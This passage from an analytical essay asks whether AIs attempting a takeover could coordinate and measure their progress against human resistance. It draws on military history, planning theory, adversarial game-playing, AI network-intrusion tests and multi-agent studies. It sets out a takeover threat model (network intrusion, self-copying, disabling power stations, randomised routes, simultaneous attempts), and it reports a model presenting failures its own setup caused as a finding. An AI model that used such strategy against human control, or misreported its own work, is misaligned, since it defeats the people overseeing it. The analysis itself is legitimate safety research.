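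That autumn, Operation Attleboro sent American and South Vietnamese troops after a Vietcong division near the Cambodian border. It eventually involved 21 infantry battalions and 24 artillery batteries. Aircraft flew in nearly 8,900 tons of supplies and dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance, and on one day gunners fired more than 14,000 rounds. On 6 November the Americans inflicted 170 casualties, while one of their own men was killed and 23 were wounded. Apart from the casualties, these figures measure the resources the Americans used. Much of the Vietcong's strength lay in its political organisation in the villages, which the Americans overlooked while they hunted for enemy units.

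Daddis shows that, contrary to common belief, the army did not judge its progress by body counts alone. It also tried to measure the security of villages and the training of South Vietnamese forces. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the body counts were more accurate than people often suppose, and were probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%. On its account, Westmoreland's strategy went wrong on the number those deaths were compared with, which was how many new soldiers North Vietnam was able and willing to send south.

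To see why this mattered more, suppose the enemy was losing 10,000 men a month. With an error of up to 20%, the American count would fall between 8,000 and 12,000. Suppose also that the enemy could replace anywhere from 5,000 to 20,000 men a month, depending on how much its leaders were prepared to bear. Even with a perfect count of the dead, Westmoreland would not have known whether he was winning. An AI that could count every damaged power station and captured soldier would have the same problem if it did not know how long people were willing to keep fighting.

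*The War in Numbers* reports that in Vietnam in the early 1960s, figures for captured weapons were much more reliable than figures for Vietcong losses. It also says that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and General Paul Harkins, Westmoreland's predecessor, pressed for statistics that showed the war was going well. After Vietnam, assessments of counterinsurgency campaigns still relied too heavily on aggregated numbers, according to a study by Ben Connable of RAND presented in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012).

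AIs with a common aim might have less reason than ambitious officers to send flattering reports to headquarters. That would reduce one source of error, but honest AIs can still misread their own results.

### AI teams with and without a checkable answer

AI systems have recently done some of their most impressive work on problems where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. They can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and took 88 hours. Translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, and checking it took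 another 17 hours. Scientific American notes that such a check all but guarantees a proof is correct.

Besides a completion test, OpenAI's staff had a related problem to measure progress by, and they used it to decide where to assign agents. They had asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations never break down and others to prove that they can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the problems they were trying, so they moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new result. Later they used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

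The staff also had a hint from outside, because they began after hearing a rumour that two famous problems of this kind had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI worked on the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. On either account, the agents did not choose their target on their own.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports similar results in software engineering (SWE).

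AI does less well when somebody has to judge the result. Epoch AI gave leading models some of its own regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and again none met the staff standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

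GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in the October tests that is relevant to measuring progress. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own experimental setup had caused them. Unlike the subordinates of McNamara and Harkins, it made this error without being pressed for good news.

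These weaknesses may not last. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates that work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test in which human judges compare an AI's work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with a professional's. When the test first appeared, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

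Epoch's October results are better evidence of how much checkability matters than the gap between the proof and the office work. In Epoch's results, the same models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. The gap could also reflect other differences, because OpenAI used thousands of agents and a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and the tasks were quite different.

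### How much of this applies to a conflict

Some parts of a takeover would resemble the proof. An agent can usually tell whether it has broken into a network, and it can check that a copy of itself runs on a new server. Large teams of AIs might do this work extremely well. Other parts, such as judging whether an official is loyal or whether a silent army has given up, would be closer to Epoch's open-ended tasks. An agent that mistakes its own faulty experiment for a discovery might also take a failed search for weapons as evidence that there are none.

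Failure also does unusually little harm in mathematics. Thousands of agents can follow bad ideas for days and waste only computing time, and one correct proof makes up for all of them. In a takeover attempt, however, a failed attack may warn its targets.

Still, the AIs would need a big enough advantage more than they would need good measures. Watts argues that the difference between the two sides' difficulties matters most in combat, and in the 1991 Gulf War the Iraqis were far more confused than the coalition. People resisting a takeover might have little idea how many AIs opposed them or which computers they could trust.

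How much a poor progress measure would hurt the AIs therefore depends on when they attempted a takeover. By the time they reached Cotra's production supremacy, they would already be running the armies and factories. People would have few weapons left to hide, so an estimate that was wrong by a third might do the AIs little harm. In an earlier attempt, people would still hold most of the weapons and operate most of the power stations. The AIs would have much more to find and much less force to spare, so the same error could make them lose.

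## What an adaptive opponent does to a plan

People who learned that AIs were trying to seize power might respond by moving their weapons, disconnecting their computers or striking first. The AIs' estimates of human strength would then go out of date, partly because the AIs had acted on them. An engineer who misjudges a river doesn't have this problem and can measure it again, because the river doesn't react to plans for a bridge.

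### Friction and reaction

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote about this difference in *On War*. He used the word friction for whatever makes war harder in practice than on paper. His example, as Garard (2023) notes in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, is a traveller who expects to cover two more stages of a journey by nightfall but has poor horses. Her modern version is an airline passenger whose plane arrives late, moves to another gate, and never leaves because the crew has run out of permitted working hours. Nobody in either story is trying to stop the traveller. The Moon programme had plenty of this kind of friction.

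*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) quotes Clausewitz's remark that in war "the will is directed at an animate object that reacts". Clausewitz was contrasting war with the mechanical arts, which work on inanimate matter, and with the fine arts, which work on human feelings that yield to the artist.

AIs might suffer less from friction than people do. Watts cites a historian's remark that Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War could stand almost anything for four days and usually cracked on the fifth. He found similar exhaustion among commanders after four days of the ground offensive against Iraq in 1991. AIs don't need sleep, though their machines break down, and they could try to wear out the people opposing them. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz had never thought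 of increasing the enemy's friction. Garard imagines Clausewitz replying that a commander unsure of his own forces can hardly be sure enough of the enemy's to do this. That reply would apply less to AIs that knew their own forces much better than a nineteenth-century general did. But they would still face an enemy that reacted to them, however well they ran their own side.

### Three routes and one guard

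Suppose an attacker has to reach a town by one of three routes, and the defender has a single guard. The attacker gets through unless the guard is on its route. If the attacker always takes the first route and the defender knows this, it fails every time, however carefully it planned the journey. If it chooses a route by rolling a die, it succeeds two times in three, even if the defender knows this.

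If the guard also chooses at random, a cleverer attacker can't raise its chance of getting through above two in three by thinking harder. It has to change the conditions, for instance by finding out where the guard is or by opening more routes. With ten routes and one guard, it would get through nine times in ten.

Planning is still useful against an opponent, because a centre can work all this out in advance. But being unpredictable takes a wider range of supplies than following a fixed plan, which makes the project less narrow. If one route crosses a river, another a mountain and the third a desert, the attacker needs boats, ropes and water tanks, but will use only one of them on any trip.

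The routes may also differ in quality. In *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987), the strategist Edward Luttwak imagined a commander who can advance along a wide, direct road or a narrow, winding one. Nobody would consider the narrow road outside war, but in war it may be the better choice because the enemy is less likely to defend a bad road.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the good road gets the attacker through 80% of the time when it is unguarded and the bad road 40%, while the guard can watch only one road and always stops anyone on it. An attacker who always takes the good road will soon meet the guard there and fail. The best policy is to choose at random, taking the bad road two times in three. The attacker then gets through about 27% of the time, whether the guard watches the good road (⅔ × 0.4) or the bad one (⅓ × 0.8), and no other policy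 guarantees a better chance. Without a guard, the attacker would do best to take the good road every time.

Luttwak did not think that bad roads are always best. A detour uses up strength, and an army much stronger than its enemy may do well to take the main road. He also observed that the less a surprised enemy can react, the more war becomes mere administration, which is close to saying that it becomes a task for planners.

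### Twenty steps or twenty tries

Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, all of which must work, and each has a 95% chance of working. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them work is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Now suppose the AIs need only one success, and can make 20 attempts that each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The second plan is much more likely to succeed, although each of its parts will probably fail. A takeover can therefore sound very unlikely or almost certain depending on whether someone lists the steps that must all go right or the different ways it could happen.

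Both calculations assume independence, which fails against an adaptive opponent. In the first plan, people might notice something after ten steps and make the remaining ten harder, cutting the chance of success at each from 95% to 80%. The chance of completing all 20 would then drop from 36% to about 6%. If nobody notices when a step fails, the AIs may be able to try it again. With two tries at each step, the chance of success per step rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing all 20 rises to 95%.

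In the second plan, people may learn from each failed attempt how to stop the next. If every failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the overall chance of success falls from 88% to about 19%, nearly all of it from the first few attempts. Twenty attempts also wouldn't help much if copies of one model kept choosing the same mistaken idea. The AIs would learn from failures too, and could raise their chances if they learned faster than people did. They might also launch all the attempts at once, before anyone could learn from a failure.

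In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that would imply a success rate of about 96% per step and an average of about 18 steps completed per attempt. The model actually averaged 22. The harder steps may have come late, but ten attempts are too few to be sure.

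### Facts that depend on the enemy

Watts argues that better sensors cannot remove this problem, although AIs that saw every countermeasure immediately could adjust to it. He extends Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge to combat, where he thinks commanders lack information for three reasons.

Some of what a commander wants to know is far away, and Watts accepts that technology may bring more of it to headquarters. Some of it is unspoken skill, such as a pilot's sense of how the others in the flight will react when something goes wrong, and he suspects that much of this will stay in people's heads. And some of it depends on what the enemy will choose to do later, so it does not exist yet and no sensor can collect it.

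His example from biology is the woman from whom everyone alive today descends through an unbroken line of mothers. Nobody who met her could have known this, even with a complete record of everyone then alive, because it depended on which families later died out. In war, too, some facts depend on what happens later. Egypt and Syria are now thought to have planned to attack Israel in May 1973 and then changed their minds, so an Israeli analyst who forecast a war in May might have read the evidence correctly and still been wrong. The change also made the attack they launched that October much harder to foresee.

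Even a planner who has all the available facts may not know what an enemy intends to do. The day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kuwait's emir had secret American photographs that plainly showed Iraqi forces massing on the border. He and his senior foreign ministry officials still thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

Watts concedes that arguments by analogy are never decisive on their own, so the failure of planned economies doesn't prove that war has the same limits. He also relies on military cases, including the difficulty of judging what the bombing of Iraq had achieved in 1991. Those cases show that some facts about an enemy cannot be known in advance, but not how much this matters. A chess player in a hopeless position can still choose any legal move, and nobody can be certain which, but every move leads to defeat. Not knowing what an enemy will decide is a serious obstacle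 only when some of the enemy's choices would change the result.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns as a plan reaches further into the future. An AI might be far better than people at tasks that last an hour or a day, but its lead would shrink over years, because events are too chaotic for anyone to foresee. Barak and Edelman think that people who used AI tools for the short tasks could compete with an AI that had long-term aims of its own.

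Simple arithmetic supports part of this. If small errors in a forecast double every day, someone who starts with errors a thousand times smaller than a rival's can forecast only about ten days further ahead. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, which makes it about as large as the rival's was at the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess to argue the other way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Someone playing against a top chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people can expect a superhuman AI to beat humanity without being able to describe exactly how it would.

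These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A chess program chooses again after every reply, so it can win by choosing somewhat better than its opponent each time, without a plan for the next 40 moves. Barak and Edelman's argument is strong against a secret scheme that must unfold correctly over ten years, but weaker against AIs that keep changing their plans, because people couldn't see far ahead either.

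But chess is an unusually favourable example. We can predict the winner because players have ratings from thousands of earlier games, and there is no such record for contests between AIs and humanity. Chess players also start with equal pieces. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, notes that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only when the sides started equal. It puts AlphaZero's rating at around 3500 and the value of an extra pawn at about 200 rating points. By the standard rating formula, a human champion rated 2850 would score about 2% against AlphaZero in an even game. If the program started three pawns down, and each missing pawn lowered its effective rating by 200 points, the champion would score about 43%.

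That estimate probably overstates how well the human would do. Programs trained to play without one of their knights, which is worth about three pawns, have since beaten grandmasters in fast games. In an early takeover attempt, the AIs would also start at a material disadvantage. Chess suggests that such a disadvantage would matter a lot, but also that strong players can learn to overcome more of it than their ratings imply.

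A program does not have to be good at everything to win. *generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, describes a chess problem that a strong program got wrong because it did not detect that its extra pieces would never lead to a win. The program can still easily beat any human player. A blind spot helps people only if they can find it and steer the game towards it.

### Go and Stratego

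In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues did this in the board game Go by training a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although ordinary amateurs could easily beat the new program. Its best-known trick led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then overlook that the ring was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

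KataGo's developers then trained it on positions of this kind. In 2024 another study, by some of the same researchers, tested three defences: this training, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

These results count against treating a superhuman player as unbeatable, but they depended on conditions that people resisting a takeover might not have. The attackers could practise on a copy of KataGo that did not change while they looked for its weaknesses, and they could lose as many games as they liked. Companies and governments can probe AI models in a similar way before anything goes wrong. This would be much harder once a conflict had begun, especially if the AIs were updating themselves.

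In chess and Go, both players can also see everything on the board. In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Players bluff, for example by advancing a weak scout as if it were a general. For years this hidden information kept Stratego programs below the level of the best human players. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a program that they had trained for only a few thousand dollars. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, one of the most successful Stratego players ever.

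The program did not need to know in advance what Niemeijer would do, because it had learned, mostly by playing against itself, to choose moves that do well against a wide range of hidden arrangements and replies. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that machines cannot replace human judgment in war because they cannot predict an enemy who reacts. Human commanders cannot predict such an enemy either, and the Stratego program shows that a machine can prepare for one without predicting each move, at least within fixed rules.

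### Networks with and without defenders

Computer networks are a closer comparison than board games, because a real takeover could involve breaking into them. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In some earlier tests, the institute had deliberately left a weak route for models to find, but this time it left none and used stronger security. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, still broke in without human help on every run that finished.

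The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

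Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic security controls but no staff who watched for intruders and responded to them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. The institute nevertheless thinks the models can probably do more than they did in this test.

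Zero Energy was therefore a very hard task without an adaptive opponent. During those 15 hours, nobody changed a password or unplugged a computer after noticing something odd. A failed step mostly just delayed the model, much as in the 20-step plan with a second try at every step.

Other researchers have added active defenders, though with an older attacking model. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., April 2026) compares AI agents' attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On a military-style network, the attackers took over all 16 computers when nobody resisted and none when a defender was active. On a company network, a defender using a leading model slowed the attackers by a factor of three and cut the number of computers lost by 45%. A smaller defending model on the company network detected the attackers ten times faster than the leading model,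 but it failed to change the login details and locked itself out. The attackers took over 11 of the 13 computers, the same number as with no defender.

In June, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (*Synthetic APTs*, 2026) ran 20 more contests and gave the defenders a 30-minute head start. The attackers broke into the company network in all ten contests there. On the military network, all ten contests ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The network affected the outcome more than the defending model or the style of attack the researchers asked for.

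The military result may exaggerate what the defenders achieved, because the June contests lasted only about 6 hours. Without opposition, attackers had needed about 48 hours in total to capture that network completely, compared with 4 hours for the company network. Balassone and colleagues think more time would have made no difference, because the attackers had run out of new things to try and were repeating the same searches well before the end. Some of the researchers also work for companies that sell AI security tools or test networks, so they have an interest in showing that AI defenders are useful.

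Both teams' main attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged only 16 of the 32 steps in the AI Security Institute's April test. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable and might do much better against an active defender. A stronger model could also defend, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements to help both sides. Stronger defense would help people only if they could trust the AI defending them.

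### What can be practised in advance

The Stratego program could practise because the rules never changed, losing a game had almost no consequences, and practice games were the same as real ones. An attack on a computer network partly meets these conditions. Attackers can often run the same software as their target and try things on it in private, so some of their plan will already have survived a good deal of resistance. AIs could also rehearse against simulated officials or generals, which would help to the extent that real people behaved like the simulations.

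Rehearsal would help less when people did something it had left out. Niemeijer could not add ten pieces, change the rules halfway through or take his flag off the board. People who were losing control of their computers could cut the power to a whole region, go back to paper and radio, or ally with a country they had distrusted the week before. The AIs might have thought of some of these responses, but preparing for each one would take equipment and information that a fixed plan would not need, and they could not test the combinations in the real world without revealing themselves.

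The air war over Germany shows how a well-prepared move can lose its value once the opponent adapts. By 1942 the British knew that strips of foil dropped from aircraft would fill German radar screens with false echoes. They waited more than a year to use them, largely because they feared the Germans would copy the idea. When they finally dropped the foil over Hamburg in July 1943, they lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%. The Germans soon changed how they directed their night fighters and later fitted radar that the foil did not jam. In a raid on Nuremberg the following March, the British lost 95 of 795 bombers, or 12%. Moonlight and a poor choice of route contributed to those losses, but the foil no longer protected the bombers as it had at Hamburg.

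The first raid with foil strips was much like a narrow priority project, because specialists could test the strips on captured or similar radar and the Germans had no countermeasure ready. The bombing campaign that followed was open-ended, and each side needed new equipment to counter what the other had just introduced. An AI takeover could change in the same way. Practice beforehand might be enough if the AIs' first move left people unable to change the outcome. But if people survived it with the means to try something new, the AIs would have to keep learning and finding new supplies during the conflict.

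## Shared purpose without central direction

If a conflict forced AIs to keep learning and finding new supplies, one centre could hardly direct everything they did, but they could still win. Neither the British nor the Germans could plan the air war in detail, and one side still won it. Anyone who expects the limits of planning to protect people therefore also needs to assume that AIs no centre could direct would be unable to act together well enough to win.

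### Organisations and spontaneous orders

Markets coordinate millions of people whom nobody directs, which seems to refute that premise, but a market has no goal of defeating anyone. *Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek, 1964) distinguishes organisations from spontaneous orders. In an organisation, such as a firm or an army, somebody arranges the parts according to a plan. A spontaneous order, such as a language or a market, forms when each member follows common rules and responds to local circumstances. Hayek compared it to iron filings on paper above a magnet, where we can predict the general pattern but not where each filing will settle. In a later lecture, Hayek (1968) argued that a spontaneous order cannot have a purpose, because nobody made it deliberately.

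On Hayek's account, attackers could share a purpose and still use local knowledge. He wrote that even an organiser has to rely largely on rules instead of specific commands, because members have knowledge that the organiser lacks and wants them to use. He thought that in the most complex organisations, commands do little more than assign jobs to people, who then fill in the details.

In 1948, the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi estimated how much one centre can coordinate, in an argument quoted in Bladel's *Against Polanyi-Centrism*. If *n* firms adjust to one another directly, he argued, a centre that makes all their adjustments for them will make only 1/*n* as many in the same time. Putting 100,000 firms under one authority would therefore slow the economy to about a hundred-thousandth of its usual rate. Polanyi said the exact figure was unimportant, and Hayek wrote to him that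 the argument "beautifully supplements mine". A very fast AI would make a better centre than a ministry, but if the parts it directed were equally fast AIs, the ratio would stay the same.

Polanyi's argument is about centrally directing every adjustment, and a group with a shared purpose may not need that. The blog wiser today (2009) quotes his example of a football team, which would be paralysed if its players had to take directions by radio. The players all want to win, and during play they mostly decide for themselves how to do it. Polanyi thought hierarchy worked better for tasks that divide neatly, such as moving a million soldiers.

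Some counting shows why it matters whether a task divides. Among 1,000 agents there are

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

possible pairs, far too many for everyone to keep in touch with everyone else. Suppose instead that every ten agents report to a manager, every ten managers to a senior manager, and the ten senior managers to one head. The organisation then needs only 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 links, at the cost of 111 managers. But fewer than 1% of the pairs share a manager. About 90% of them sit under different senior managers, so a message between them has to pass through the head.

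A hierarchy works well when agents deal mainly with close colleagues, as when each regiment boards its own train. But if any agent may suddenly need to deal with any other, the head becomes a bottleneck. P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity* describes Polanyi's similar argument against planning, which is that in a large group, a chain of authority can adjust far fewer relations than the members could adjust among themselves.

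### Orders that leave room for judgment

Armies have long faced this problem, and many have dealt with it through delegated command, in which the centre sets the purpose and subordinates decide how to act in local conditions. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, wanted an order to contain only what a subordinate could not decide alone. The Germans later called this *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. The US Army adopted much of it in its 1982 field manual, when it was preparing to fight larger Soviet forces in Europe, and now calls it mission command. An American order includes the "commander's intent", a short statement of the operation's purpose, so that officers can still act sensibly when their instructions no longer fit the situation.

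In *Command in War* (1985), the military historian Martin van Creveld described two ways to cope with uncertainty. A commander can collect and process more information, or arrange the army and its tasks so that each part needs less of it. He thought the most successful armies had usually relied on the second.

One of his cases is Napoleon's victory over Prussia on 14 October 1806. Napoleon won at Jena and believed he had beaten the main Prussian army. That army was about 20 kilometres away at Auerstedt, where Marshal Davout, with some 27,000 men, was defeating more than twice as many. Napoleon didn't know about Davout's battle until afterwards, and he didn't need to, because he had organised his army into corps that could each fight alone for a day.

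The risk of delegation was also clear that day. Marshal Bernadotte's corps was close enough to help but took part in neither battle. Historians still argue about whether he misunderstood his orders or was content to let Davout, whom he disliked, struggle alone.

A subordinate can do as much damage without any such motive. In September 1914, German headquarters told General Alexander von Kluck to keep his army behind the neighbouring army and guard the flank that faced Paris. Kluck was already ahead of that army and thought waiting would let the French escape, so he pressed on, believing this served the purpose of the order. The French attacked his exposed flank a few days later, and the Germans lost the Battle of the Marne.

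### Whether copies would escape the price

Copies of an AI might not turn against one another as Marshal Bernadotte turned against Napoleon. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that organisations lose much of the advantage of size to agency problems, which arise when people who act for an organisation have aims of their own. The parts of an AI system need not have separate preferences. Such a system could also keep secrets better, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

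Wei Dai (2019) argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that human companies eventually stop growing because coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees. Copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly whatever people can, could ask each other for information and expect honest answers, which would remove most of those costs. On efficiency alone, Wei Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

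The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that copies could still know different things. His own trouble in large companies had been that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand easily, not that he wanted something different from his employer. Wei Dai answered with the economist Robin Hanson's idea that each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only when coordinating them would bring an unusual gain. This is close to delegated command, and Dai's answer means conceding that the centre would leave most decisions to others.

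Shah came to agree that conflicting aims cause more trouble than the costs he had raised. Wei Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matched values can still coordinate badly. Wei Dai also recalled that many intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the boldest version of the argument in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and then absorb what they had learned, with almost no miscommunication. If this worked, it would weaken Shah's objection and remove the agency problem. Patel has only 25% confidence in this picture, and he thinks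 even such a firm would need an outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, to keep its internal plans grounded in reality. AIs in a conflict would have no profits to measure and might lack any other good measure of progress.

Copies also think alike, which creates a difficulty that human teams rarely face. Suppose ten copies have to disable ten power stations and cannot communicate. If they all reason that the same station matters most, they will all go there and leave nine untouched. If each chooses at random, they will reach between six and seven stations on average. They could agree beforehand that copy number three takes the third most important station, but this works only if they all rank the stations the same way. A copy that has learned something new will rank them differently, which will upset the division of work.

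### How AI teams do on different tasks

Current AI teams lack the abilities Patel imagines, but they show which tasks benefit from teamwork. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving each arrangement a similar computing budget. In centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned work and combined the results. Members of decentralised teams debated, and members of independent teams did not communicate. The table shows how much better or worse each kind of team did than a single agent.

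| Task | Centralised | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Software repair | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The financial work divided well, because one agent could read the news while another read company filings, but crafting in the game did not. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, then used much of its budget on messages about them. Across all tasks and arrangements, teams did about as well as single agents on average (−0.3%).

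Some parts of a takeover, such as searching thousands of networks for weaknesses, would divide as well as the financial work did. An operation in which each step depended on the last would be more like crafting the wall, and AIs might do better to give all of it to one copy.

Even two agents can get in each other's way. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but the agents often had to change overlapping code. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features. The agents could message each other at any time, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not raise their success rate, partly because they sent vague or late messages and broke their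 promises. These misunderstandings occurred even though both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

Much stronger models have come out since then, but they may not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 team runs, found 14 ways to fail, and concluded that better models alone would not eliminate them all. Good organisation has already helped, as when OpenAI's staff coordinated the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

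At Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, engineers at first let agents of equal status claim tasks through a shared file that only one could change at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Removing this restriction helped, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The engineers got much further after they divided the agents into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who carried them out. Hundreds of workers wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. The engineers also tried adding an agent to resolve conflicts between workers, but dropped it because it became a bottleneck. Lin is describing his own company's product, and the amount of code does not measure the browser's quality. Still, the arrangement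 that worked resembled delegated command more than detailed central direction.

A different design did well without planners. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents published their findings in a shared store and searched it as people search the web. Each search returned only a few results, so agents did not have to read more as the group grew. The store ranked findings partly by how often other agents had built on them. In one test, agents looked for 20 contradictions planted among 320 passages of software documentation. One agent found 10.6% of the contradictions, and eight agents found 57.5%. When an agent failed partway through, the remaining agents did about as well as if it had never joined.

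No agent in this system gave orders or had a special role. The ranking worked somewhat like prices in a market, since an agent could see from it that others had found something useful, even without knowing all their reasons. Unlike people in a market, though, the agents were all working on the same task. If this also works in a conflict, AIs could share a purpose and use local knowledge without a headquarters directing them.

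Mixed arrangements may be better still, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 settings, from fully centralised to fully decentralised. An intermediate setting was best in five of six comparisons. But 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate, so if the setting made no difference, an intermediate one would still come out best about five times in six by chance. They also found that no setting was best for every kind of task, which is easier to accept and agrees with Kim and colleagues.

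### Shared blind spots

Adding copies does little good if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time and the group decides by majority vote. If the errors are independent, a group of three will be wrong 2.8% of the time and a group of seven only 0.3%. If the agents all make the same errors, a group of any size will be wrong 10% of the time.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions among AI agents that were answering questions or writing code. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. When teams of identical models failed, they had fewer communication problems than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from mistakes, probably because they shared blind spots. Mistakes in reasoning occurred in 35% of both failed and successful discussions.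 Premature agreement distinguished the failures, occurring in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones.

The models in these discussions were fairly weak, and stronger ones may be better at changing their minds. But access to evidence helped far more than any change to the team. On two sets of questions, letting agents look things up cut the failure rate from 75% to 36%. In a conflict, an opponent would try to deny the AIs such evidence or falsify it.

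### When an opponent interferes

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) simulated four defenders trying to keep two or four intruders out of an area for 40 seconds, with AI models controlling both sides. In one kind of team, a commander gave every defender its task. In another, the defenders bid for tasks and divided them using a fixed auction procedure. In a third, each defender chose its own task.

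In runs without falsified reports, intruders got through 32% of the time against the team with a commander, 29% against the independent defenders and 15% against the auction team. All three teams had the same aim, so a shared aim was not enough to produce good coordination. Removing the commander didn't help much either, and the three-point difference could easily be chance. The auction helped because it stopped several defenders from chasing the same intruder. It let each defender act on what it knew while keeping their choices compatible, much as Hayek thought rules should.

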